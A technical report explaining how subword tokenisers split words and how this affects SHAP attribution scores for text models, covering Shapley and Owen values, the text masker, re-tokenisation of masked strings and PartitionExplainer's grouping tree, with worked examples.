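# Subword tokens in SHAP explanations of text models, and what they do to word-level scores

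## How tokenisers and SHAP divide a text into units

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each unit of the input an attribution score, which measures how much that unit raised or lowered the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

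In a table of medical records, the units are columns, such as age and blood pressure. Text has no columns, and most language models read it as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In its usual configuration, SHAP scores each token. For a film review containing "disappointing", it may therefore give three scores for that word, one per fragment, and none for the word as a whole.

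### Why tokenisers cut words

A language model stores one learned vector for each entry in its vocabulary, so the vocabulary has to be finite. If it held only whole words, "love", "loving", "loved" and "lovingly" would each need an entry, and every word outside the list would be replaced by the same "unknown" symbol. *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers library, compares this with a vocabulary of single characters. That vocabulary is tiny and covers everything, but it makes sequences long, and "l" alone carries far less meaning than "love". Subword tokenisation is a compromise that gives common words their own entries and builds other words from fragments.

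Most words that tokenisers split are of a few kinds. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) examined 100 rare words from their German training data, all outside the 50,000 most frequent. They counted 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with a transparent affix, such as *süßlich* ("sweetish"). A competent translator could often work out such a word from its parts without having seen it before, and Sennrich and colleagues expected a network to learn to do the same.

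The tokenisation algorithm byte pair encoding (BPE) came from data compression. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Hugging Face's toy corpus contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. In this corpus, "u" is followed by "g" 20 times and by "n" 16 times, so "ug" enters the vocabulary first and "un" second. Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. It uses a byte-level variant of BPE, which starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so it can represent any string.

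WordPiece, which Google's BERT uses, also merges pairs, but it scores each pair by dividing the pair's frequency by the product of the frequencies of its two parts. On the same toy corpus, "g" and "s" score higher (5/(20 × 5) = 0.05) than "u" and "g" (20/(36 × 20) ≈ 0.028). BPE never forms "gs" here, because after its first merge every "g" is already part of "ug". A third algorithm, Unigram, starts with many candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones.

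All three split words using statistics rather than a list of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The cuts sometimes fall between meaningful parts anyway, so "annoyingly" may become "annoying" and "ly", but often they do not. Even short words can be split. The WordPiece model in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) split "Jet" into "J" and "et", and "feud" into "fe" and "ud".

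In the Hugging Face forum thread *Tokenizer decoding using BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT2*, a user ran the same text through four models and asked where the strange symbols came from. The second half of the text came out as follows.

| Model | Tokeniser | "outweigh the needs of the few" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | WordPiece | `out` `##weig` `##h` `the` `needs` `of` `the` `few` |
| GPT-2, RoBERTa | byte-level BPE | `out` `we` `igh` `Ġthe` `Ġneeds` `Ġof` `Ġthe` `Ġfew` |
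| XLNet | SentencePiece | `▁outweigh` `▁the` `▁needs` `▁of` `▁the` `▁few` |

The six words become eight tokens in the first two rows and six in the last. BERT and GPT-2 both split "outweigh" into three tokens, but in different places, and neither keeps "weigh" whole.

The symbols mark word boundaries. BERT's "##" means that the token continues the word to its left, while "Ġ" and "▁" both stand for a space before the token. The "▁" comes from SentencePiece, a software library that runs BPE or Unigram on raw text and treats the space as an ordinary symbol. This makes it usable for Chinese and Japanese, which put no spaces between words. *SentencePiece* (2018), the paper that introduced the library, calls the result lossless tokenisation because a program can rebuild the (normalised) text from the tokens alone.

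Anyone rejoining the fragments into words has to interpret a missing "Ġ" correctly, because it can mean different things. In the table, "out" lacks the mark because it opens a text, and "we" because it continues a word. Punctuation can lack it too. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* gives the example "Hello, how are you?", typed with two spaces before "you". Before subword splitting, GPT-2's tokeniser separates the comma from "Hello" and gives it no "Ġ", so a program that joined every unmarked token to the one before it would turn "Hello," into one word. BERT's tokeniser also separates the comma, and it drops the extra space. The tokeniser of T5, another Google model, splits only at spaces, so "Hello," and "you?" go into the next stage whole.

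### The Shapley value

Take a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which assigns a number to every coalition, that is, to every subset of players taking part. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is how much the value changes when $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore $i$'s average marginal contribution over all orderings.

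With two players there are only two orders, and the sum fits in a few lines. Suppose, as an invented case, that a tokeniser cuts the one-word review "charmless" into "charm" and "less", and that a sentiment model gives these outputs, positive for praise and negative for criticism:

| Visible fragments | Output $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| "charm" | 0.7 |
| "less" | 0.0 |
| "charm" and "less" | −0.6 |

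Both weights equal 1/2. For "charm", joining first changes the output by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and joining second changes it by −0.6 − 0.0 = −0.6. For "less" the two changes are 0.0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and −0.6 − 0.7 = −1.3. Hence

$$\phi_{\text{charm}}=\tfrac12(0.6)+\tfrac12(-0.6)=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{less}}=\tfrac12(-0.1)+\tfrac12(-1.3)=-0.7.$$

The scores sum to −0.7, which is the change in output from when nothing is visible (0.1) to when the full word is visible (−0.6). This report calls that property additivity. Game theorists call it efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. In game theory, "additivity" is instead a rule about adding two games together, as in the four properties listed in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review of SHAP for language processing.

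A cruder method deletes each fragment in turn from the full word and records the change. This gives −0.6 for "charm" and −1.3 for "less", which add up to −1.9, although the full word changes the output by only −0.7. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use an even simpler two-player game to prove that such leave-one-out scores break additivity.

A player that never changes the output always scores zero, but a score of zero doesn't mean the player had no effect. "Charm" raised the output by 0.6 in one order and lowered it by 0.6 in the other, so its average was zero.

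### Hiding parts of a text

To apply the formula to a model, SHAP needs a value function that gives the model's output when only some of the players are known. Lundberg and Lee define it as an expectation, $v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S]$, the average output over inputs $z$ that match the actual input on the players in $S$. This average is hard to estimate, and they describe two simplifying assumptions, that the features are independent and that the model is linear.

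For text, SHAP hides players with a component called the text masker. According to its documentation, the masker returns a single masked version of the text, with no averaging. A mask token usually replaces the hidden players. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, calls this a single-reference value function. It describes the choice of value function as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation, because it determines what "absent" means.

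It also decides where the scores start from. The base value $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with no player visible. Mosca and colleagues describe it as the model's average prediction, which fits Lundberg and Lee's definition. For the library's text explanations it is something narrower, the output for a completely masked text. Additivity then reads

$$f(x)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i .$$

SHAP's notebook *Using custom functions and tokenizers* applies SHAP to a BERT model that sorts sentences by emotion, with "i didnt feel humiliated" as one example. For sadness, the base value is −1.84 in log-odds, and the scores are −0.197 for "i", −0.092 for "didnt", 1.217 for "feel" and 6.54 for "humiliated". Together they add up to 5.63, the model's output for the full sentence up to rounding. The probability of sadness rises from about 14% for the masked text to more than 99% for the full sentence.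 The explanation also shows a mistake by the model, since the negation "didnt" barely changes the score.

The scores are only guaranteed to add up to the model's output if the model returns the same output each time it is given the same masked text. Classifiers normally do this, but chatbots that sample their answers do not. Naudot and colleagues show that additivity can then fail, because two draws for the same coalition no longer cancel, and that storing and reusing the first draw restores it. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the formula runs over all coalitions, and 20 players already have more than a million. The library avoids most of that work by grouping neighbouring tokens and scoring groups before their members, which produces a variant of the Shapley value called the Owen value. The notebook's scores are Owen values, and they still add up to the model's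 output.

Lundberg and Lee's best-known result is a theorem that only one set of scores satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: features missing from the input score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution at least as large in every coalition. The theorem holds for a given mapping from players to model inputs, and that mapping includes the choice of players. If the players are words instead of fragments, a different set of scores is the unique one. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two, despite the reputation it has given SHAP for having no arbitrary parts.

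### Scores for tokens, readers of words

In practice, the tokeniser usually determines the units. SHAP's masker hides tokens "according to the given tokenizer", and for a transformer (the type of network that includes BERT and GPT-2) users normally supply the model's own tokeniser. *More Than Words* (2021), a paper on explaining text classifiers, starts from the same arrangement. According to SHAP's documentation, its text plots show the explanation as coloured text, with red over tokens that raise the output and blue over tokens that lower it. If the tokeniser has split a word, the colour can change in the middle of it.

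In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Doubts about the tokenization strategy and the explanation of models through SHAP*, a practitioner described using BERT to classify documents and SHAP to explain the results. SHAP highlighted pieces of words, which the poster's boss would not accept. The proposed remedy was a new tokeniser that kept words whole. The poster objected that the vocabulary would be enormous and that the project had only about a hundred documents to build it from. BERT would also need retraining, because everything it had learned was tied to the old pieces.

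These objections to the remedy are sound, but the poster was wrong to accept its premise that whole-word highlights are impossible while the model uses WordPiece. SHAP's players can differ from the model's tokens. In the "humiliated" example, the notebook gave SHAP a small function that splits text at spaces and punctuation, so the players were words, while BERT still applied its own tokeniser to every masked sentence. Players can also be larger than words. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong, 2025) masked whole phrases found by a grammatical parser.

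The other approach keeps the fragments as players and combines their scores afterwards. Recent applied work often does this. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, adds up the token scores within each word, reasoning that bias is easier to interpret in words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) also describes summing the scores of all tokens whose characters overlap with a word, then labelling the word unsafe if the total exceeds a threshold. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) reports a "hierarchical" aggregation from subwords to words for a model that detects cognitive impairment from speech, but doesn't give the formula in its account of that step.

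Users can also mistake word fragments for a sign that the model is poorly trained. In the forum thread *Strange shap analysis for text classification with BERT*, a user working with Italian text found "gessato" ("pinstriped") highlighted in two parts, "ges" and "sato". The user had ruled out the tokeniser as the cause and suspected that the model, trained on about 1,200 phrases, had failed to learn good features. Someone replied that the parts were probably just separate tokens. The model may well have been poor, as its training curves suggested, but the split was not evidence of that.

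Both threads mix three questions that the word "gessato" helps to separate. The first is what the score of "sato" measures, since SHAP obtains it partly by running the model on "ges" followed by a gap, a string that no Italian would write. The second is which formula, if any, turns the scores of the two fragments into the score that "gessato" would have had as a single player. The third is what even a correct word score would reveal about the model's internal processing. Ghosh found that one bias detector's word scores were larger on average for sentences it wrongly flagged than for those it rightly flagged, and describes this as stronger "internal evidence". However, SHAP had only compared outputs for differently masked sentences, and those comparisons do not show whether a network joins "ges" and "sato" into one word somewhere in its layers.

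## What happens when SHAP hides part of a word

To score "sato" in "gessato", SHAP has to run the model on some texts that contain "ges" without "sato" and others that contain "sato" without "ges". The Text masker builds these texts. By default it passes the model a string, not a list of tokens, so the model's tokeniser has to split the masked text again and can split it differently.

### From text to mask and back to text

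The Chinese-language debugging notes *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* trace how versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the library process one sentence. The same steps apply to the phrase "outweigh the needs", which BERT's tokeniser splits into `out`, `##weig`, `##h`, `the` and `needs`.

1. The masker calls the tokeniser and asks where each token starts and ends in the text. It cuts the original string at those positions, and each segment keeps any space that follows it: "out", "weig", "h ", "the " and "needs". The "##" marks were never in the original string, so the segments lack them.
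2. SHAP supplies a binary mask, a list that marks each segment as visible or hidden. A tree that groups neighbouring tokens decides which combinations it tries.
3. The masker copies the visible segments and puts a mask token in place of each hidden one.
4. It joins everything into one string. The code around the model tokenises this string and runs the model on the result.

SHAP outputs masked text as a string by default, according to its documentation, so BERT could apply its own tokeniser in SHAP's "humiliated" notebook. SHAP's wrapper for text-generation models also tokenises the sentences it receives.

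The debugging notes test the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment. The model rated the full sentence more than 99.9% positive. With all eleven tokens hidden, it received eleven mask tokens in a row and rated them 33% positive. With only the second half visible, it received five mask tokens followed immediately by "if you have no taste.", and the rating was 4.6%. No space separated the last mask token from "if", because that space belonged to the hidden segment "! ". The missing space made no difference here, because DistilBERT treats "if" as a separate word either way, but missing boundary information matters more inside a split word.

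### Tokens that the original text did not contain

BERT's vocabulary has separate entries for "able" at the start of a word and "##able" as a continuation. If SHAP hides the first half of a word split into "read" and "##able", the new string contains a mask token followed by "able", with no sign that "able" was a continuation. The table shows how this happens with "outweigh", where ■ stands for the mask token.

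| Hidden segment | String sent to the model | Tokens after the second split |
|---|---|---|
| none | outweigh the needs | `out` `##weig` `##h` `the` `needs` |
| "h " | outweig■the needs | `out` `##weig` `■` `the` `needs` |
| "weig" | out■h the needs | `out` `■` `h` `the` `needs` |
| "out" | ■weigh the needs | `■` `weigh` `the` `needs`, if the vocabulary contains "weigh" |

BERT's tokeniser works from left to right and takes the longest vocabulary entry that fits. A fragment therefore stays the same token as long as everything before it in the word is visible. Once SHAP hides an earlier fragment, the tokeniser treats the rest as a new word. In the last row, two visible fragments that the original split had separated may even merge into one token, the ordinary word "weigh".

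For BERT, these rows are inferred from how the masker builds its string and from the default behaviour of Hugging Face's tokenisers, which set special tokens aside before splitting the surrounding text, rather than recorded from a run. Hugging Face's source code for the T5 tokeniser documents a related effect. In its example, "Hello" is followed by one of T5's placeholder tokens and a full stop. An older mode of the tokeniser inserts a space token between the placeholder and the full stop, although the text has no space there, and the newer mode does not. The older output would make sense if the tokeniser was treating the full stop as the start of a new piece of text. A user can check a particular word in BERT by running the tokeniser on the masked string.

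GPT-2 should behave differently because its tokeniser marks the start of a word, not its continuation. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* uses GPT-2 to predict what follows "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". The tokeniser splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns". If SHAP hides "unic", the string contains "...orns", and the tokeniser separates the dots from the letters. The remaining "orns" still has no space before it, so it should keep the vocabulary entry it had in "unicorns".

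With byte-level tokenisers, hiding one segment can also change the word after it. Some of these tokenisers report token positions that leave out the space in front of the token. The masker then attaches that space to the preceding segment and removes it when it hides that segment. The next word would change from "Ġthe" to "the", a different token, even though SHAP counts it as visible.

None of this breaks additivity. The same mask always produces the same string, and with everything visible the masker rebuilds the original text. Re-tokenisation can still move credit between fragments. In the invented "charmless" example of the previous section, the output for "less" alone was 0.0, and the scores were 0 for "charm" and −0.7 for "less". Suppose the model had read "less" there as the separate word, and would have returned −0.3 for the fragment "##less". With that value in the formula,

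$$\phi_{\text{charm}}=\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)+\tfrac12(-0.6+0.3)=0.15,$$

$$\phi_{\text{less}}=\tfrac12(-0.3-0.1)+\tfrac12(-0.6-0.7)=-0.85.$$

The total is still −0.7, but "charm" now has a positive score. The whole difference comes from how the tokeniser processed one masked string.

### Token ids, placeholders and collapsing

The masker's `output_type` option can avoid the second split. When it is set to "token_ids", the masker returns token ids, the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary, so "##weig" remains "##weig" whatever SHAP hides beside it. The model function must then accept token ids. The one in the "humiliated" notebook expects strings, so it would have to be changed. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, has a class for text tokens that takes a string from the user and likewise passes token ids to the model.

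Many models, including GPT-2, have no mask token, so SHAP's masker replaces hidden text with three dots instead. An older copy of SHAP's source code also chooses the dots automatically when a user combines a text-generating model with a Hugging Face tokeniser. An ellipsis is ordinary text that appears often in training data. This makes it a less unusual input than a mask token, but also a less neutral one, because writers use it to show hesitation, omission and irony.

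Whether SHAP uses the fallback depends on the tokeniser it is given, not on the model. The word-splitting function in the "humiliated" notebook has no mask token attached, so by the documented rule SHAP must have replaced hidden words with three dots, even though the model was BERT.

The option `collapse_mask_token` replaces a run of hidden tokens with a single placeholder. The documentation doesn't explain its default setting, "auto", but two examples suggest that it collapses runs of the three-dot placeholder and leaves runs of real mask tokens alone. In the SHAP notebook, texts of 4, 21 and 10 words have base values for sadness that are identical to five decimal places, as they would be if every fully hidden text collapsed to the same three dots. In the DistilBERT trace, eleven hidden tokens became eleven mask tokens.

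If SHAP doesn't collapse consecutive mask tokens into one, hiding all of "outweigh" leaves three masks, while hiding "needs" leaves one. The number of masks is therefore some evidence that the missing word is longer or rarer. Collapsing them removes this evidence but shortens the text and shifts the position of everything after the hidden word.

Changing a sentence's length can by itself distort SHAP scores. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) extended an older SHAP algorithm that replaces hidden tokens with tokens from a set of background texts. Some of those replacements were separators, which changed the sentence's length and received high scores as a result. Switching to mask tokens removed this artefact and made the method 60 times faster, because it no longer had to run through the background texts.

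### When the visible fragments reveal the hidden one

In the GPT-2 notebook, SHAP gives "unic" a score of 0.463 and "orns" a score of 0.741 for the next word "cave". Some of the masked texts used to compute the score for "orns" may contain "a herd of unic..." without "orns". A language model may be able to infer the missing ending, as most readers could. If it does, adding "orns" provides little new information, and the score for "orns" falls.

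Suppose a word raises a model's output by 0.9, the tokeniser splits it into three fragments, and any one fragment is enough to produce the full increase. Another word in the text is a single token and raises the output by 0.5, independently of the first. Whatever order the tokens are added in, the first of the three fragments adds 0.9 and the other two add nothing. Each fragment comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3. The unsplit word gets 0.5 and ranks first among the tokens, although the split word contributes almost twice as much.

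Leave-one-out scores would be worse here. Each fragment would get zero because the other two are always enough to identify the word. The three Shapley values still add up to 0.9.

A score of 0.3 is a fair share for each fragment, because the model needs only one of the three. It is a mistake, though, to read the 0.3 on the most brightly coloured fragment as the importance of the whole word.

One reason to expect such guessing is that Google trained BERT to predict hidden tokens from their surroundings. The original procedure, as described by the deep-learning library Keras, selects tokens at random and replaces each with a mask token or a random token, or leaves it unchanged. This often hides one fragment of a word and leaves its neighbours visible, so it trained the original BERT to make the kind of guess that lowers a fragment's score. In 2019 Google released versions of BERT trained with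 whole-word masking, which hides all the fragments of a chosen word together, because the original task was too easy for words split into several tokens.

### Inputs the model was not trained on

The model may not infer a half-hidden word from the remaining fragments. Its output may instead change because the input is unusual. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the kind of data used in training.

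Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a BERT model that is trained to classify the sentiment of single dictionary words and then explained by replacing each word with the mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the sentiment data. That output depends largely on the model's initial weights, random seed and training settings. These factors therefore also influence the explanation, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

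Earlier critics had argued that when features are replaced, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reject that argument for a single trained model, because replacing the features clearly caused the output to change. They object instead that people misinterpret what the change is evidence of.

Splitting a word makes the explanation more vulnerable to this problem. The score of "charm" in "charmless" depends on the model's outputs for four inputs: the full word, each fragment alone and the fully masked text. Only the first input is intact. If SHAP treated the whole word as a single player, it would no longer use the two partly masked inputs, but it would still use the fully masked text.

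BERT is a partial exception, since its original training included half-hidden words. But those examples paired a mask token with "##able", whereas SHAP's default string leads to a mask token followed by "able". Passing token ids instead of a string would keep SHAP's inputs closer to BERT's training examples. The inputs would still be unusual, because BERT's training selected only about 15% of tokens for prediction, while SHAP may hide nearly the whole text. Training for a specific task, such as sentiment, usually involves no mask tokens.

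To isolate the effect of unusual splits, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models the same questions from 20 benchmarks, split into tokens in three ways: the usual way, a random finer split, and single characters. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model retained.

| Model | Random split, all benchmarks | Characters, all benchmarks | Random split, multiple choice | Characters, multiple choice |
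|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 59.2% |

The models that did best with normal tokens also lost the least performance, and finer splits generally hurt performance more. All three did worse on multiple choice than on questions with free-form answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer recovers by reading its own output, which has normal tokens. A classifier doesn't write any output to read back, so the multiple-choice columns are the better guide for SHAP.

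A further test used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They correctly repeated words split into unusual tokens in 90.8% and 92.0% of cases, respectively. When they had to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which the other word was correctly spelt but unusually split, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The models recognised the words but could not tell an unusual split from a misspelling. If a classifier has the same weakness, part of a fragment's score could reflect an apparent typing error.

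Unusual splits can also improve results. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the same digits in threes from the right instead of the left. So when SHAP compares two masked texts, a difference in output can come partly from a change in how the tokeniser splits the text visible in both, as well as from the fragment SHAP added.

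These experiments provide less evidence about the gap itself. Zheng and colleagues kept every character, while SHAP removes some, and they tested text-generating models rather than BERT classifiers. A model that handles "unicorns" split into eight pieces may still misread "unic" followed by dots.

Hase and colleagues propose training models on masked inputs so that these inputs become familiar. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label in which only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens remain. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to masked inputs. It helped far more than choosing a better way to replace tokens. Because the method removes tokens at random, the copies would contain many half-hidden words. However, it requires retraining, so it cannot fix the explanation of a model already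 in use. The training copies would also have to be masked in the same way as the inputs SHAP uses for the explanation. A model trained on masked token ids would still receive unfamiliar tokens if SHAP later passed it strings.

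## How the SHAP library groups tokens and shares out credit

The SHAP library usually explains text models with PartitionExplainer. It chooses which masked texts to run and turns the model's outputs into scores. To save time, it arranges the tokens in a tree and divides credit from the top down, first between long stretches of text, then between phrases, and finally between single tokens. Other tools build on it, such as ferret, a library for comparing explanations of language models, which uses it with SHAP's standard text masker.

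SHAP limits the number of model runs, so it often stops partway down the tree of token groups. A word's score can then depend on how many tokens the tokeniser split it into.

The steps below follow a copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* older than version 0.52.0, the release listed in depscope's *shap*. The current SHAP documentation describes the same method and options, but details such as default limits may differ between releases.

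### The Owen value

The Owen value, which dates from 1977, differs from the Shapley value in the orders it averages over. It sorts the players into groups and uses only the orders in which the members of each group join directly after one another. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, defines it for a division $B$ of the players into groups as

$$\phi_i(v,B)=\frac{1}{|\Pi(B)|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(B)}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

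where $\Pi(B)$ is the set of permitted orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in order $\pi$.

Fulop compares the two values in a game with three players, two of which can replace each other. Here is a text version with invented outputs. The tokeniser splits "unicorns" into "unic" and "orns". The model returns 1 if the input contains "no" and at least one of these fragments, and 0 otherwise.

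| Grouping | "no" | "unic" | "orns" | "unicorns" in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| "unic" with "orns" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "no" with "unic" | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

If "unicorns" were a single token, it and "no" would each get 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other. When the word is split, the ordinary Shapley values of its two fragments add up to only 1/3. Grouping the fragments restores the word's total to 1/2, but grouping "no" with "unic" reduces it to 1/4, which is worse than not grouping at all. That grouping permits four orders for adding the tokens. Adding "no" switches the output to 1 in three of them, adding "unic" does so in one, and adding "orns" does so in none.

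According to SHAP's documentation, a group of correlated features always gets the credit it would have had as a single unit. For a word, this holds only if the tree has a branch that contains all of the word's fragments and nothing else.

PartitionExplainer uses groups within groups. Fulop points out that game theorists call the result a Winter value, after a 1989 extension of Owen's idea, and that SHAP's documentation wrongly calls it an Owen value. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* now mentions both names and describes Winter values as recursive Owen values. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) develops a general scheme for such values on a tree. At every fork in SHAP's binary tree, all the tokens of one branch join before any token of the other. For 11 tokens, this permits 1,024 of the almost 40 million possible orders.

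The California notebook describes these values as a good estimate of ordinary Shapley values, but its evidence comes from housing data. The two kinds of value can differ only where three or more players interact, as "no", "unic" and "orns" do. Such an interaction is likely when a negation is next to a word split into several fragments.

### How SHAP builds the tree

The text masker builds a new tree for each text. As the debugging notes *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* explain, every token starts as its own group. SHAP computes a merge score for each pair of neighbouring groups, joins the highest-scoring pair, and repeats until one group is left.

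For "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the notes record these steps:

- SHAP first forms the pairs "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no".
- "Taste" joins "have no", and the pairs then grow into "what a great movie" and "if you have no taste".
- Each punctuation mark joins the words before it, and only then do the two halves of the text join each other.
- The two special tokens that DistilBERT adds at the start and end of every text come last.

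SHAP does not parse the grammar to form these groups, even though they look sensible. *SHAP源码之Masker*, a walkthrough of the source code, prints the tree for "Hello, world! My name is Yiling He." The simple tokeniser in this example drops the punctuation and numbers the seven words from 0 to 6. New groups get numbers from 7 upwards.

| Numbers joined | New group | Number of new group |
|---|---|---|
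| 0 and 1 | Hello world | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | My name | 8 |
| 4 and 5 | is Yiling | 9 |
| 9 and 6 | is Yiling He | 10 |
| 7 and 8 | Hello world My name | 11 |
| 11 and 10 | the whole text | 12 |

The tree joins "Yiling" to "is" before adding the surname, and it groups "My name" with the greeting instead of with the rest of its sentence. No branch contains just "Yiling He", so the guarantee about group credit does not cover the full name.

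SHAP's *text plot* provides some evidence that fragments of a word get their own branch of the tree when the tokenizer is WordPiece. It explains a DistilBERT model's ratings of film reviews and shows "lovable", "Stinks" and "fetched" each as a single chunk of two tokens. The plot takes its chunks from branches of the tree, so in all three cases SHAP joined the fragments to each other before joining either to a neighbouring word.

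The word "I'm" is also split between two chunks in the same output. One chunk ends with "INSPECTOR: I'" and another begins with "m here to sack one of your teachers." BERT's tokeniser treats the apostrophe as punctuation, so the "m" after it is a separate token without the "##" mark. The tokeniser also cuts "He's" at the apostrophe, but its pieces stay in the same chunk.

These examples fit a rule that joins pieces marked "##" early, but they don't prove that every SHAP release has one. They provide no evidence about GPT-2 or XLNet, whose tokenisers mark the start of a word instead. A rule based on "##" would have no effect there, and "unic" could end up in a branch with the word before it. Releases also differ in how they handle tokenisers. Version 0.45.0 fixed text masking "with certain tokenizers", according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shap*.

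A user can check this with the masker's `clustering` method, listed in the SHAP documentation, which returns the tree for any text as a matrix. The first two columns correspond to the "numbers joined" in the table above. If "unic" is token 8 and "orns" is token 9, some row should join 8 and 9. A word of three fragments needs two rows, one to join the first pair and one to add the third fragment.

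### Splitting the largest effects first

With the tree in place, PartitionExplainer works through it as follows.

1. It runs the model on the fully masked text and on the full text. The difference between the two outputs is the credit to divide, and all of it starts at the top of the tree.
2. It takes the entry with the largest effect from a queue. Each entry consists of a group, a context (the other tokens that are visible) and a weight.
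3. It adds each of the group's two branches to the context separately and runs the model on these two masked texts.
4. Each branch now has two measured effects, one with the other branch hidden and one with it visible. Both go into the queue with half the previous weight.
5. When an entry for a single token comes up, SHAP multiplies its effect by its weight and adds the result to the token's score.
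6. SHAP repeats steps 2 to 5 until the queue is empty or it has used up its permitted number of runs.

The outputs in the debugging notes are enough to redo the main split of the film sentence by hand. In log-odds for "positive", they are:

| Visible text | Output |
|---|---|
| none | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" | 8.45 |
| "if you have no taste." | −3.03 |
| both | 8.78 |

With the second half masked, the first half raises the output from −0.69 to 8.45, an increase of 9.14. With the second half visible, the increase is from −3.03 to 8.78, or 11.81. The average increase is 10.47. The second half lowers the output by 2.34 on its own but raises it by 0.33 when the first half is visible, for an average of −1.00. The two averages add up to 9.47, the full difference between the masked and the unmasked text.

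SHAP ranks the entries in its queue by effect size times weight, and this order affects the result when SHAP stops early. If the members of a group have opposite effects on the output that nearly cancel out, the group's effect is small and SHAP splits it late or never. Every part of a phrase that combines strong praise with equally strong criticism could therefore look unimportant.

Early stopping is also less predictable for two other reasons. If a model has several outputs, such as one for each emotion, SHAP ranks each queue entry by the output that changes most. The explanation for "sadness" may be coarse because SHAP used its runs on differences in "joy". SHAP also breaks ties in the queue at random, so two explanations of the same text can differ slightly if both reach the limit.

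According to the notes, each level of the tree has four times as many entries as the one above, so steps 2 to 6 take $2(n^2-1)/3$ model runs for a balanced tree over $n$ tokens. That is 170 runs for 16 tokens and 682 for 32. Exact Shapley values for 16 tokens would take 65,536 runs.

An unbalanced tree takes more model runs, because each fork above a group doubles the number of contexts in which SHAP has to test that group. The film sentence has 11 ordinary tokens, and splitting their tree completely would take 122 runs. But the two special tokens sit above them at the top of the tree, which raises the total to 494. SHAP never hides those two tokens, so the extra runs add no information. According to the notes, the model received the same masked text four times.

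### Credit left on unsplit groups

The older copy of the source sets a default limit of 500 runs. When SHAP reaches the limit, it leaves the remaining credit on the groups that are still in the queue. A second step then passes this credit down the tree, dividing it at each fork in proportion to the number of tokens on either side. If $d_g$ is the credit left on group $g$ and $|g|$ is its number of tokens, the final score of token $t$ is

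$$\phi_t=d_t+\sum_{g\ni t}\frac{d_g}{|g|},$$

where $d_t$ is the credit that SHAP measured for the token itself and the sum runs over all larger groups that contain it.

Every token in an unsplit group gets the same share of the credit, so a word gets as many shares as it has tokens. If a group containing only "not" and "disappointing" has 0.8 left to share, and the tokeniser splits "disappointing" into "dis", "appoint" and "ing", each of the four tokens gets 0.2. "Not" then scores 0.2 and "disappointing" scores 0.6.

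| Tokens in the group | Share per token | "not" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, dis, appoint, ing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| not, disappointing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

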